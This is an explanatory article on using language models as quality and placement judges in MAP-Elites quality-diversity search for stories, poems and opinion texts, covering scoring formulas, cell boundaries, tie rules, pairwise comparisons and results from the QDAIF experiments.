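# Language models as judges of quality and diversity in MAP-Elites search

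## How MAP-Elites works and where a language model enters it

MAP-Elites is a search algorithm that collects good solutions of many different kinds, whereas an ordinary optimisation algorithm looks for one best solution. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed description of it. The user chooses a few properties that vary between solutions. The algorithm divides the range of those properties into a grid and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. In early applications the solutions were mostly robots, neural networks and other things that a computer can measure. Since 2023 researchers have also run it on stories and poems, using a language model (a program that has learned to continue text) to judge how good each text is and what kind it is.

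### Why collect many texts

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that in creative work, people like to see a range of stories or poems from which to choose or take ideas. Someone who wants a poem about rain, for example, often can't say in advance whether it should be solemn or silly, and would rather pick from ten than receive one. The paper's method, QDAIF, is MAP-Elites with a language model as judge.

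A single quality score also makes every poem compete with every other. If the score favours sonnets, an excellent limerick loses to a mediocre sonnet and the search discards it. Mouret and Clune compare this to making butterflies and bacteria race against bears and badgers, an analogy they take from earlier work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. A search that kept only the winners of such a race could discard even the fastest butterfly.

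Variety can also help a search find its best single solution. A search that only improves on its current best solution tends to get stuck near where it started. Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns. The best network MAP-Elites found was better than the best from a conventional evolutionary algorithm that optimised only for performance. When they traced the ancestry of four elites, they found that the lineages had passed through distant parts of the grid. They call these data preliminary. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that MAP-Elites reached a top speed of 0.40 metres per second with a simulated six-legged robot after 20 million trials, against 0.21 for random sampling, which is a weak baseline.

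### The grid and the loop

An *axis* is a property by which the search sorts texts, such as genre or tone. Each axis is divided into intervals or categories, and a *cell* is a combination of one from each axis. For example, the axes form (haiku or limerick) and tone (happy or dark) give four cells, one of which is "dark haiku". The *archive* is the grid of cells together with the texts stored in it. A cell's *elite* is the text stored there, which is the highest-scoring one found for that cell so far.

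Two functions do all the deciding. The quality function *f* takes a text *x* and returns a number, *f(x)*, which is higher for better texts. The placement function *d* takes the same text and returns the cell where it belongs, *d(x)*. The search begins by scoring and placing a few starting texts. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
2. Make a varied copy of the parent, the child *x′*.
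3. Compute *f(x′)* and *d(x′)*.
4. Look in the cell *d(x′)*. If it is empty, store the child there. If it already holds a text *y*, put the child in its place when *f(x′)* > *f(y)*, and otherwise discard the child.

This short example run on the four-cell grid uses invented poems and scores, on a scale from 1 to 10. It starts with one dark haiku about rain on a field, which has a score of 5.

| Round | Parent | Child | *d* | *f* | Outcome | Sum of stored scores |
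|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | rain on a field | dark haiku | 5 | stored | 5 |
| 1 | dark haiku (5) | rain on a child's boots | happy haiku | 6 | cell empty, stored | 11 |
| 2 | happy haiku (6) | a man who loved puddles | happy limerick | 4 | cell empty, stored | 15 |
| 3 | dark haiku (5) | a flood at night | dark haiku | 7 | beats 5, replaces it | 17 |
| 4 | happy limerick (4) | ducks in a gutter | happy haiku | 5 | loses to 6, discarded | 17 |
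| 5 | dark haiku (7) | a plumber in a flood | happy limerick | 6 | beats 4, replaces it | 19 |

In round 4 the search discards a haiku that scored 5 but keeps a limerick that scored 4, because a child competes only with the occupant of its own cell. In round 5 the better limerick has a haiku as its parent, which a search limited to limericks would not have had.

Two numbers sum up an archive. The *QD score* ("QD" for quality-diversity) adds up the quality scores of all the elites:

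QD score = Σ *f*(elite of cell *c*), over all filled cells *c*

For the finished toy archive, this is 7 + 6 + 6 = 19 out of a possible 40. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold at least one text, here 3 out of 4, or 75%.

The QD score counts every region of the grid equally and puts diversity ahead of quality, as Pugh and colleagues (2016) explain in *Quality Diversity*. In the toy example, adding a first dark limerick with a score of 3 would raise the total from 19 to 22, while improving the happy haiku from 6 to 8 would raise it only to 21. An archive with two poems scoring 10 and 9 and two empty cells would also total 19, so it helps to read coverage alongside the QD score. The maximum QD score also depends on the set-up. In the experiments of Bradley and colleagues, it is 20 for a row of 20 cells with scores from 0 to 1, and 250 for a grid of 25 kinds of poem with scores from 1 to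 10. QD scores from different grids, or from different judges, are not comparable.

Coverage is also hard to interpret. A cell can be empty because the search failed to fill it or because nothing could fill it, as with a combination of height and weight that is physically impossible for a robot. Mouret and Clune therefore divide the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled. Nobody knows that second number for texts, so the practical measure is the share of all cells that are filled. Cully and colleagues' robot search had filled 68% of its map after a million trials, compared with 38% for random sampling.

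### Scores and axes that a computer can measure

Before language models were used as judges, *f* and *d* were measurements. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) searched for short Python programs that each build a two-dimensional walking robot from point masses and springs. A physics simulation runs each robot on flat ground for a fixed time, and the quality score is the distance the robot covers. The grid's axes are the robot's initial height, width and mass, each divided into 12 intervals, which makes 1,728 cells. Each run started from one mediocre hand-written program and generated just over a million children. Most starting programs led to a nearly full grid.

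This search already used a language model, but only in step 2. The model had been trained on programmers' code edits. Given a robot program and a short message, such as "Small change to make_walker function", it proposed an edit. The simulator, rather than the model, determined whether the edit was an improvement and what sort of robot it produced. Anyone could check these results by rerunning the simulator.

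The same kind of rule is harder to write for genre. A program can label a story horror if it contains enough words like "blood" and "grave", but it may then include a love story set in a hospital and miss a ghost story told in plain domestic language. Tone is even harder to measure, since irony can reverse it without changing a word. Bradley and colleagues consider it very difficult to write robust rules for genre by hand, and they list moods and cultural references among the things that low-level measures miss.

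Even poetic forms with a countable definition can be hard to classify by rule. Bradley and colleagues began their poetry search from a three-line poem about green fields in the rain, which they label a reflective haiku. Its lines have six, seven and eight syllables, so a program that required the textbook five, seven and five would have rejected it. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how one defines "haiku", and anyone writing a rule has to choose a definition in advance.

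### The three jobs a language model can do

In the MAP-Elites loop, a language model can write the child, score it, or place it in a cell. These jobs are separable, and researchers have combined them in different ways.

**Writing the child.** *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual technique, few-shot crossover. The model needs no special training, and the prompt doesn't tell it to change anything. The program lists several elites, often three, with a separator between them, and has the model continue the text. Language models continue text in likely ways, so after three spy stories the model is likely to write a fourth. The program cuts the output at the next separator and keeps the text before it as the child. The technique is called crossover because the child can mix features from its several parents.

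Meyerson and colleagues used binary strings, where resemblance is easy to measure, to check that the children a language model generates resemble the parents in its prompt. Three parents were enough for the model to produce valid new strings reliably. When the parents were close to all ones, the children were closer to all ones than to all zeros, and the reverse held for parents close to all zeros. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often copied a parent.

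Step 4 creates the pressure towards quality by determining which texts survive to serve as examples. Such a prompt therefore doesn't need an instruction to write a *better* text. Inheritance is also indiscriminate, so if an elite holds its place because of a tic of phrasing, the tic goes into the next prompt with the rest of the text.

To generate stories, Bradley and colleagues prompted the model with three examples, each under a heading that began "Here is a random example of a fantasy story" and named a spy and a politician as the characters. The search ran for 2,000 or 5,000 rounds, depending on the grid. It generated stories from three hand-written seed texts for the first 50 rounds and from the archive after that. For poems, they instead gave GPT-4 one stored poem and asked it to write a new one, inspired by it, in another form and tone.

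**Scoring the child.** In a second experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, the scoring falls between measurement and judgement. They took gloomy quotations, such as Homer Simpson's advice never to try, and searched for more cheerful versions at varying distances from the original. The quality score was the probability that a sentiment classifier, a network trained only to classify sentiment, gave to the label "positive". Distance was measured using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes for texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The single axis was the distance between the new sentence's embedding and the original's, divided into 30 cells.

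The search beat a control that sampled only from the starting sentences on all three quotations. Far from the original quotation, though, it often repeated a sentence such as "You are the best that ever happened to me!" several times. This text scored well because it was very positive and *f* measured only positivity. The researchers could have replaced the classifier, but they could not have used written instructions to make it penalize repetition.

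A researcher can instruct a prompted judge by writing a question in plain English, such as whether a story is of high quality and free of repeated sentences. A program then turns the model's answer into a number.

**Placing the child.** The same method works for *d*. The model is asked whether a story is horror or romance, or which of five tones a poem comes closest to, and the answer determines the cell. In QDAIF, a language model does all three jobs. For the stories, a smaller model wrote the texts and a larger one judged them; in the main poetry experiment, GPT-4 did both. These models date from 2023. A newer model can take over any of the jobs without a change to the loop, but how well it judges has to be tested.

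*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evolve mathematics problems for training, without using one to judge their quality. A model rewrites the problems, and a model also sorted the starting problems by setting, such as economic or recreational. To score a problem, the system has the model in training attempt it several times and a program check the answers. The score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. This is highest at *p* = 0.5, so it favours problems the model can solve but not reliably. A garbled problem that nobody can solve has *p* near zero and is soon replaced. A creative-writing search lacks this safeguard because poems have no answer key.

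| Work | What evolves | What writes the child | Quality *f* | Placement *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | robot programs | language model trained on code edits | distance walked in simulation | height, width, mass |
| Meyerson and colleagues | sentences | language model, few-shot crossover | sentiment classifier | embedding distance from the original |
| Röpke and colleagues | mathematics problems | language model, on instruction | computed from measured solve rate | setting, with starting labels from a language model |
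| Bradley and colleagues | opinions, stories, poems | language model, by crossover or on instruction | prompted language model | prompted language model |

### What follows when the model supplies both functions

Step 4 keeps or discards a text, and the only facts about the text it uses are *f(x′)* and *d(x′)*. When a prompted model supplies both, its answers define "good" and "different" within the search. The QD score is then a sum of the judge's quality scores, and coverage is the share of cells to which the judge has assigned a text. Neither number includes readers' opinions, so a rising QD score is evidence of better and more varied writing only to the extent that the judge is right about both quality and difference.

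A language model can put a poem in the wrong cell even when a simpler rule, such as counting lines, would have caught the error. Bradley and colleagues print a three-line poem, beginning "Emerald seas sway beneath", that GPT-4 classed as a romantic sonnet and rated 7 out of 10, although a sonnet has fourteen lines. The search still treated the poem as a sonnet, so it could fill an empty sonnet cell and count towards coverage.

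Aleph Alpha's May 2023 blog post *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, which describes an early version of the same project, gives an example for the quality score. The search evolved reviews of the film *Die Hard*. Its quality score, *f*, was the similarity between the embedding of each review and that of a reference phrase, "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". This was a stand-in for whether the text read like a real review, as the researchers did not yet prompt a model for the score. By round 500, the search had filled one of the most positive cells with "This is review for the movie Die Hard." That text contains no information about the film, but *f* rewarded it for being very close to the reference phrase.

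## How a judge's answers become a quality score and a place on an axis

A language model answers in words, but the last step of the MAP-Elites loop needs a number for quality and a cell for placement. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes two ways of converting the words into these. For opinion pieces and stories, the judge chooses between two words, and a program measures how strongly it favours one. For poems, GPT-4 gives a rating from 1 to 10 and picks a genre and a tone from two lists.

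### What the prompts ask

The table paraphrases the questions that Bradley and colleagues put to their judges.

| Texts | Quality | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Is the text closely related to the topic of someone saying whether they like vegetables and plant-based foods, and why? (yes or no) | What is the sentiment? (positive or negative) |
| Stories | Is this a high-quality short story containing a suspicious spy and a rich politician? (yes or no) | What is the genre? (horror or romance) How does it end? (happy ending or tragedy) |
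| Poems | Rate the quality from 1 to 10. | Which of five genres is the poem closest to? Which of five tones? |

For the opinion pieces, "quality" means only that the text is on topic. The prompt doesn't cover style, argument or repetition, which leads to some odd rankings. One hand-written seed text recommends vegetables for their nutrients in two tidy sentences. When a copy of it turned up in one run, the judge gave it 0.679 out of 1, probably because the writer never mentions liking or disliking vegetables. Another text, whose narrator states a preference for scrambled eggs three times in almost the same words, got 0.998. That score fits the prompt, because the narrator does express a preference about vegetables and gives a reason for it.

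The prompt for stories also lists good flow and an interesting plot as marks of quality, and repeated sentences, titles and web addresses as faults. A single yes-or-no answer covers all of this, so a low score could mean a dull plot or a missing spy. Checklist scoring, which turns each requirement into its own question, would separate the two. The prompt for endings defines a happy ending as one where the protagonist succeeds and lives happily, and a tragedy as one where the protagonist fails and the characters or their world are doomed. The prompt for genre does not define its terms.

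The poetry prompt also gives no criteria for a good poem, so GPT-4's own standard determines the rating. Bradley and colleagues noticed that the higher-rated hymns, limericks, ballads and sonnets tended to be longer and closer to the conventions of their form. These two tendencies can conflict. The paper prints two limericks, one with the usual five lines, which GPT-4 rated 7, and one with five stanzas, which it rated 9.

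The judge for opinions and stories was a 70-billion-parameter model from Aleph Alpha that the researchers had trained further to follow instructions. This training raised its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 60% to 96%. On a harder test, judging whether one passage supports or contradicts another, its accuracy rose from 34%, which is close to guessing, to 58%. It could therefore tell praise from complaint, but it was weak at the close reading that the story prompt requires. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 judged the poems.

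### From two words to a number

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2, and all other words 0.2 between them. If we count only the two permitted answers, the share of "yes" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The same number follows from the gap between the two log-probabilities:

Δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

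score = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

In this example Δ is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the score is again 0.75. The second line is the logistic function, which squeezes any gap into the range from 0 to 1. The formula is an inference: Bradley and colleagues write only that they derive the estimate from the logarithm of the probability of one response versus the other. But the scores in their tables fit it closely. All of the following values appear there:

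| Gap Δ | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The values in between fit too. The score 0.777, which is common in the tables, corresponds to a gap of 1.25, while 0.818 corresponds to 1.5 and 0.852 to 1.75. Almost all of this judge's scores match gaps that are multiples of 0.25, to within rounding. The most likely explanation is that the software computed the log-probabilities at low numerical precision, though the paper doesn't discuss it. The judge's scale therefore has far fewer distinct values than three decimal places suggest, which matters for ties and for the width of cells.

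The search would keep the same elites if it compared the gaps directly, because a larger gap always gives a larger score. But the formula does affect the QD score. Improving an elite from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1 adds 0.231 to the total, while improving it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Ten improvements of the second kind add less than 0.05 together, while filling one empty cell with a text whose gap is 0 adds 0.5. Late in a run, a nearly flat QD score can therefore hide large changes in how strongly the judge favors "yes".

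### Confidence is not degree

With "positive" and "negative" in place of "yes" and "no", the same calculation gives a text's position on the sentiment axis. A position of 0.95 means that the judge is much more likely to answer "positive" than "negative", but the text isn't necessarily more enthusiastic than one at 0.85. Similarly, a person asked whether it is above freezing outside would be equally sure at 15°C and at 35°C.

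Among the published texts, the sober recommendation of vegetables for their nutrients scored only 0.679 for quality but 0.999 for positive sentiment. A text that begins "I am in love with vegetables!" scored 0.995 for positive sentiment. If the axis measured enthusiasm, the second text would have the higher sentiment score.

The middle of the axis has the same problem. A text can land near 0.5 because its writer is lukewarm, because it mixes praise and complaint, or because the judge can't tell what the writer thinks. A lukewarm text doesn't always land there, either. In one seed text, the writer disclaims any opinion about vegetables and then observes that some people prefer vegetarian diets and others meaty ones. A copy of it got 0.378, fairly close to the middle. Two generated texts open with almost the same disclaimer, but in one the writer adds that vegetables are no better than meat,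 and in the other the writer feels ashamed of not eating vegetables. Both got 0.029, close to the negative end.

Bradley and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the judge's probabilities and the actual level of sentiment to poor calibration. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 for "positive" are positive. Poor calibration can distort an axis, but even a perfectly calibrated judge's probabilities wouldn't measure how positive a text is. The judge would give nearly 1 to every plainly positive text, whether mild or ecstatic, and only unclear cases would fall in the middle.

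The direct way to measure how strongly a text shows a trait is to ask the judge for a rating or a comparison. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, did this with political texts. For example, they had models rate how negative a campaign advertisement was on a scale from 1 to 9, or decide which of two advertisements was more negative. A sentiment axis for opinion pieces could use either kind of question. Each has its own weaknesses, described later in this section.

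### Where to put the edges of the cells

To turn a position between 0 and 1 into a cell, Bradley and colleagues divided the axis into 20 cells, numbered 0 to 19. The cells are uneven, with most of the edges near the two ends, rather than equal slices of 0.05. Each row of the table below shows a cell from the upper half of the axis and its mirror image in the lower half. The log-odds of a probability *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), are the same quantity as the gap Δ and are negative for the lower cells.

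| Upper cell | Position | Lower cell | Position | Log-odds (upper cell) | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50–0.80 | 9 | 0.20–0.50 | 0–1.39 | 1.39 |
| 11 | 0.80–0.90 | 8 | 0.10–0.20 | 1.39–2.20 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.90–0.95 | 7 | 0.05–0.10 | 2.20–2.94 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 0.95–0.96 | 6 | 0.04–0.05 | 2.94–3.18 | 0.23 |
| 14 | 0.96–0.97 | 5 | 0.03–0.04 | 3.18–3.48 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.97–0.98 | 4 | 0.02–0.03 | 3.48–3.89 | 0.42 |
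| 16 | 0.98–0.985 | 3 | 0.015–0.02 | 3.89–4.18 | 0.29 |
| 17 | 0.985–0.99 | 2 | 0.01–0.015 | 4.18–4.60 | 0.41 |
| 18 | 0.99–0.995 | 1 | 0.005–0.01 | 4.60–5.29 | 0.70 |
| 19 | 0.995–1 | 0 | 0–0.005 | above 5.29 | no limit |

Seven of these cells lie above 0.95 and seven below 0.05, where an even grid has one cell each. Two cells lie between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with twelve in an even grid. For grids with two axes, the researchers used ten cells per axis and again concentrated them near the ends.

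The uneven cells also differ in width on the log-odds scale. Cell 10 is six times as wide as cell 13, which is slightly narrower than the quarter steps in which the judge's answers seem to move. Cells 13, 14 and 16 each contain only one possible value (gaps of 3, 3.25 and 4), as do their mirror images. The smallest possible change in the judge's answer therefore moves a text in any of these six cells to a neighbouring cell, and a reader is very unlikely to notice such a change.

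Even so, the method treats each cell as an equal step along the axis. One of the comparison methods needed distances between texts, so Bradley and colleagues rescaled the judge's scores to make all the cells the same width. A position of 0.35 became 0.475, and 0.9975 became 0.975. Moving from 0.995 to 1 then counts as much as moving from 0.2 to 0.5.

They also tested uneven cells against even ones, and the result depended on the axis. For sentiment, the uneven grid spread the generated texts more evenly, had better elites in its cells and reached a significantly higher QD score. With even cells, most texts piled up at the two ends and the middle cell stayed empty. Rounding may partly explain the empty cell, because the slice from 0.45 to 0.50 covers gaps from −0.20 to 0, and no quarter step falls inside it.

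For horror versus romance, the even grid did better, again by a significant margin. This time stories piled up in the middle cells of the uneven grid, and its horror half lacked high-scoring stories. Bradley and colleagues conclude that the judge's probabilities track genre more accurately than they track sentiment.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Each QD score covers only the cells of its own grid, so a higher score shows that those cells were easier to fill with texts the judge rated highly, not that equal steps between cells look equal to readers. The reversal also has a simpler explanation. Most opinions about vegetables are clearly for or against, so the judge answers confidently, and extra cells at the ends separate texts that would otherwise share a cell. A story about a spy and a politician often has little to do with either horror or romance, so the judge's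 answers fall nearer the middle, where the even grid has more cells. Testing calibration would require readers to rate how frightening or how positive each text is, but the readers in this study only chose among three labels.

The printed stories also make the case for even cells less clear. With the even grid, the most horror-like cell held a story about a spy who steals jewels from a politician who has lead doors and has intruders shot (quality score 0.98). With the uneven grid, the same cell held a story about a "spook" who plans to poison a politician and make a stew from his organs (0.81). The even grid's end cell covers everything from 0 to 0.05, and the story with the highest quality score in that range is kept, however faint its horror. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They consider the even grid's steadier progression more predictable, but find that the uneven grid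 produces stranger and more strongly contrasting stories.

### Stories that fit neither word, or both

The choice between "horror" and "romance" works well for a haunted house or a honeymoon. It works less well for a tax fraud. Here are three invented cases, with the probabilities that a judge might give to each word before the program discards all other answers:

| Story | P(horror) | P(romance) | Position, from horror (0) to romance (1) |
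|---|---|---|---|
| A widow falls in love with the ghost that is killing her neighbours | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| A spy photographs a tax return | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| A spy dines with a politician and steals a key | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The first story is both horror and romance and the second is neither, yet they get the same position and compete for the same cell. In the third case, the judge gives 97% of the probability to other words, perhaps "thriller", but the formula uses only the ratio between the two permitted answers, so a faint preference for "romance" over "horror" puts the story well into the romance end. Instructing the judge to reply with one of the two words usually pushes most of the probability onto them, which makes such extreme cases rarer but still gives the judge no way to reply "neither".

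The published results include something like the third case. In one story, a politician named Harry tries to find out what a spy named Jean is up to, while Jean tries to uncover Harry's secret agenda. The story stops there. Both human readers labeled it neutral, but the judge placed it in cell 13, which means it assigned romance a probability of at least 0.95.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, with a format in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. When more than one answer is defensible, a forced choice reflects both how the rater understands the text and how the rater picks among the defensible answers. People and language models may pick differently even when they understand the text in the same way. In a test with five commercial models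 that rated the toxicity of online comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several right answers.

The axis for endings shows the same difficulty as toxicity ratings, though the two measure different things. In one story, a politician discovers that a new assistant is a spy, and the spy then sends secret recordings to the politician's rival. The ending is tragic for the politician but a success for the spy. The prompt refers to "the protagonist" and leaves the judge to decide who that is. The judge placed the story near the tragic end of the axis, while one reader called the ending happy and the other chose neutral.

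A third option, "neither", would deal with the tax return. Two separate yes-or-no questions, one about horror and one about romance, would also separate the tax return from the widow and her ghost. But this requires a second question for every story and a second axis, which multiplies the number of cells to fill. Showing the judge examples doesn't solve the problem if they are all easy. In one variant, Bradley and colleagues put two, four or eight labelled stories ahead of the new one, but each is plainly horror or plainly romance, so they don't show how to label a story that is both or neither.

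### Ratings and label lists

For poems, GPT-4 rates quality from 1 to 10, and that rating is the quality score, with no further calculation. In response to a separate prompt, GPT-4 picks the closest of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and the closest of five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective).

With a list of labels, the cells are unordered categories, so confidence isn't confused with degree and nobody has to choose edges. But the judge must pick one label, even though a poem can easily be both dark and mysterious. Because the prompt asks for the "closest" label, a poem gets one even when nothing on the list fits. Some of the poems that GPT-4 classed as hymns have several five-line verses like a limerick's. The researchers suspect that religious imagery and the number of verses led to that label. GPT-4's labels can also be inconsistent. In one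 version of the search, it had to write a poem of a given genre and tone, and when it later judged the result, it sometimes chose a different label from the one it had been given.

When GPT-4 rated the same poem several times, the ratings differed by at most one point. Bradley and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the labels. One point is still a lot on this scale, because the poems they print as examples of different quality are all rated 7, 8 or 9. It matters more because the search rates each poem only once and stores the result. Suppose every poem written for a cell deserves a 7, and GPT-4 gives such a poem an 8 one time in five. After ten poems, the chance that at least one has received an 8 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the cell's score has probably risen by a point although the poems haven't improved. Rating each challenger several times and averaging would reduce this effect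 but require several times as many ratings.

Newer work has found that models tend to use only part of a rating scale. Licht and colleagues call this heaping. When they had Llama-3.3-70B rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. Different models' ratings bunched around different numbers, so their agreement was moderate at best. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a model's ratings of academic papers were mostly 6 or 7.

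A simple remedy is to look at the probabilities behind the number. Instead of taking the rating that the model writes, a program multiplies each possible rating by its probability and adds up the results:

rating = Σ *s* · P(*s*) / Σ P(*s*), over all points *s* on the scale

Suppose one poem gets an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, while another gets an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.4 and 7.9. Scoring poems by this average combines QDAIF's two techniques, asking a question about degree and using the judge's probabilities.

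The evidence for averaging is good. In tests by Licht and colleagues, it gave better measurements than either plain ratings or comparisons between pairs of texts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. It also reports that, with averaging, judges did better in 30 of 40 cases when they answered immediately than when they first reasoned step by step. Reasoning first probably puts most of a judge's probability on a single score, so averaging changes little.

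Averaging requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. It also helps less when the model puts nearly all its probability on one number, and Licht and colleagues found that the larger of two Llama models concentrated its probability much more than the smaller one. They used a scale that stops at 9 because some models split 10 into two tokens, which complicates the calculation. QDAIF's 1-to-10 scale for poems could have this problem. The models Licht and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer ones may spread their probabilities differently.

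### What happens when scores are equal

In standard MAP-Elites, a tie leaves the older text in its cell. Ties are rare when the score is the distance a robot walks, but common when it is a whole-number rating. Once a cell holds a poem rated 9, only a poem rated 10 can replace it, even if a later poem rated 9 is better.

The two-word method also produces ties because of the quarter steps. Bradley and colleagues list elites from late in a run on the opinion pieces, covering five cells on each of two grids, and all ten have quality scores that round to 0.99. At that level, one more quarter step adds a thousandth or two to the score. So the search either chooses between texts based on differences that may mean nothing, or finds no difference and keeps whichever text came first.

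For poems, the researchers changed the rule to add randomness to the search. A new poem whose rating equals the current elite's replaces it with a probability of 50%. The stored poems keep changing, so later poems have more varied parents, but the archive can lose a good poem to a worse one whenever GPT-4 gives both the same rating. After three tied challengers, the original poem has a one-in-eight chance of remaining. The rule also favours newer poems, since the newest of the tied poems has a 50% chance of holding the cell and the one before it at most 25%.

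Neither rule affects the QD score, because replacing a text with one that has the same rating leaves the sum unchanged. But once the ratings in a cell reach their practical ceiling, timing or luck largely determines which text is there at the end of the run.

### Comparing texts instead of rating them

Another way to define quality is to show the judge two texts and ask which is better. This seems well suited to MAP-Elites, which only has to decide whether a new text beats the one already in its cell. To turn many such comparisons into scores, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which is named after two statisticians and has no connection with the QDAIF paper. It gives each text *i* a hidden strength *z* and assumes that

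P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*zᵢ*) / (e^(*zᵢ*) + e^(*zⱼ*))

This is the same logistic function as before. A text whose strength is 1 higher than its rival's wins 73.1% of the time. A program looks for the strengths that best fit all the observed results.

The usual objection to pairwise judging is that it takes too many comparisons. Comparing every pair among 2,000 texts, one for each round of a typical story search, would take almost two million. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing only some of the pairs and using the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the rest. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), a study of corporate climate disclosures, compares each text with *k* randomly chosen others and uses its expected win rate as the score, which takes *k* comparisons per text. MAP-Elites can use far fewer than two million if each new text is compared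 only with the occupant of its cell. Even with each pair judged in both orders, 2,000 rounds then need at most 4,000 comparisons.

The search would then have no quality scores to add up into a QD score. A win rate could take its place, but only against a fixed set of opponents. Opponents drawn from the archive would improve as it did, so a text that wins half its comparisons late in the run could be much better than one that won half early on.

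The evidence on whether comparisons are more accurate than direct ratings is mixed. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees* cites a 2024 experiment by Raina and Gales in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged the difficulty of 658 reading-comprehension questions. Its ranking from comparisons had a correlation of 0.404 with the true difficulty, against 0.183 for its direct estimates. Licht and colleagues also found that comparisons did better than plain ratings, though not better than averaged ones. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgements.

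*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms* reports that comparisons matched human scores for academic papers better than ratings did, but that the advantage disappeared after correcting for how high or low each method tended to score. This suggests that ratings ordered the papers about as well as comparisons did, and that their scores were just too high or too low. Only the order of two texts matters within a MAP-Elites cell, so if the finding also holds for poems, comparisons would mainly help with ties.

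Comparisons also have faults that ratings don't, such as sensitivity to the order of the candidates. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested four models on choosing which of two passages better answered a search query. Swapping the passages reversed the preference in about 24% to more than 45% of cases, depending on the model. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was usually right. A search could therefore run each comparison in both orders and keep the current elite when the verdicts conflict, but this would treat a large share of comparisons as ties, which is the problem comparisons were supposed to solve.

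The other fault is inconsistency across several texts. A judge may prefer the flood haiku to the boots haiku, the boots haiku to the duck haiku, and the duck haiku to the flood haiku. *Who can we trust?* describes such cycles as a pervasive problem with language-model judges. In a MAP-Elites cell they could be worse than a wrong rating, because each new poem would beat the current elite, the archive would keep changing, and after three replacements the cell could hold a poem no better than the first. Storing a rating for each elite prevents this, because under the standard rule a cell's rating can only go up.

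These results come from passages, exam questions and academic papers, which differ greatly from haiku, so they can only suggest what would work in a creative-writing search. They suggest a combination that takes fairly little compute. The judge would rate every poem, a program would average over the judge's probabilities for each rating, and the judge would compare two poems directly only when their ratings are too close to separate. This would preserve the QD score and replace the random choice between tied poems with a judgement of the poems.

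## What the creative-writing experiments found

QDAIF beat nearly every alternative that Bradley and colleagues tried on the judge's scores for opinion pieces, stories and poems. Its advantage over the simplest alternative, a fixed prompt, disappeared when people read samples of the opinion pieces and stories. They rated the fixed prompt's texts slightly higher, and the two methods were nearly equal on a measure that also rewards variety.

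### Opinions and stories

The researchers used one grid for opinions, sorted by sentiment, and three for stories, sorted by genre, ending, or both. The maximum QD score is 20 for each one-axis grid and 100 for the two-axis grid, which has 100 cells.

The generator was a 13-billion-parameter model from Aleph Alpha, much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter judge. It could write at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an opinion and 100 for a story, so a "story" here is a paragraph. Each search started from three hand-written seed texts. Those for opinions ranged from a recommendation of vegetables to a complaint about them. The researchers ran every method five times with different random numbers.

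The paper's main text gives 2,000 rounds for every method and grid, but an appendix gives 5,000 for grids with two axes. The discrepancy would affect the comparison only if some methods ran for more rounds than others, and the main text gives the same number for all of them.

The four main baselines use the same generator and differ in where the examples in its prompt come from:

| Method | Examples in the prompt | Steered by the judge's quality score | Steered by the judge's axes |
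|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | the three seed texts, always in the same order | no | no |
| Shuffled prompt | the three seed texts in random order | no | no |
| Random search | any texts generated so far | no | no |
| Quality-only search | the 100 texts with the highest quality scores | yes | no |
| QDAIF | elites from the archive | yes | yes |

To compare the methods, the researchers had the judge score every text each method produced and assign it to a cell, then added up the best score in each cell. This gives even the fixed prompt an archive, although it didn't use one while it ran.

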